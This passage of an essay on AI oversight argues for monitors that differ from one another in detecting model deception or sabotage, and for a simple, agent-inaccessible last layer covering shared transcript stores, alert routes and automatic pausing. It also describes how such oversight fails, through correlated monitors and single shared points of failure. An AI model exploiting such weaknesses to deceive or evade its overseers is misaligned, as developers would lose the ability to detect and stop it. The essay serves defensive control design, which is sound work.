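The case for variety is stronger for detection. Nobody can write a small, verified program that recognises deception or sabotage in general, so the monitors that look for them have to be large and fallible. The studies of 2025 suggest that adding more monitors of the same kind does little good. A model given two wrong answers almost never recovers the right one, and a long chain of overseers can perform worse than a short one. A monitor with different information helps more, such as a classifier that reads internal activity, a log kept by the network equipment or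 an evaluator from another organisation. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from what happened in July, and now combines several layers so that the failure of one doesn't leave it unprotected.

Using a variety of overseers has drawbacks that their number alone doesn't show. More monitors produce more false alarms. Sharing responsibility among many parties can also leave no one responsible, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the many-hands problem. Each overseer may assume that another has checked the difficult case. However different the overseers are, they will probably share a few parts, such as the stored transcripts, the route by which alerts travel and the means of stopping a run. A failure in one of these can disable every overseer at once, as a power fault did with the ring of monitors.

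A small last layer makes sense for these shared parts because none of them has to recognise deception. The store has to keep what it receives, the alert has to arrive, and the stop has to work. Engineers can build each of these simply, run it on equipment that the agents can't reach, and let outsiders test it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines include a system that calls a person and can also pause a run automatically. The automatic pause is safer than relying on the person to press the button, just as the gate G was safer than M because the robot stood still when G crashed.

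The decision to start again after a pause is one part of the last layer that can't be made small. Somebody has to judge whether the danger has passed, often while a product is delayed. A developer can at least say in advance who makes that decision, what evidence they need and who else will see it.

Most of the money should go to overseers that differ from one another, since detection is the harder and more expensive problem. But a list of the parts the overseers share should come first, because it costs little to write and without it a developer may pay for five monitors that all depend on one log. An outside auditor could then test the whole process by planting a transcript of known misbehaviour in a practice run, arranging for nobody to answer the alert, and checking that the run still stops.
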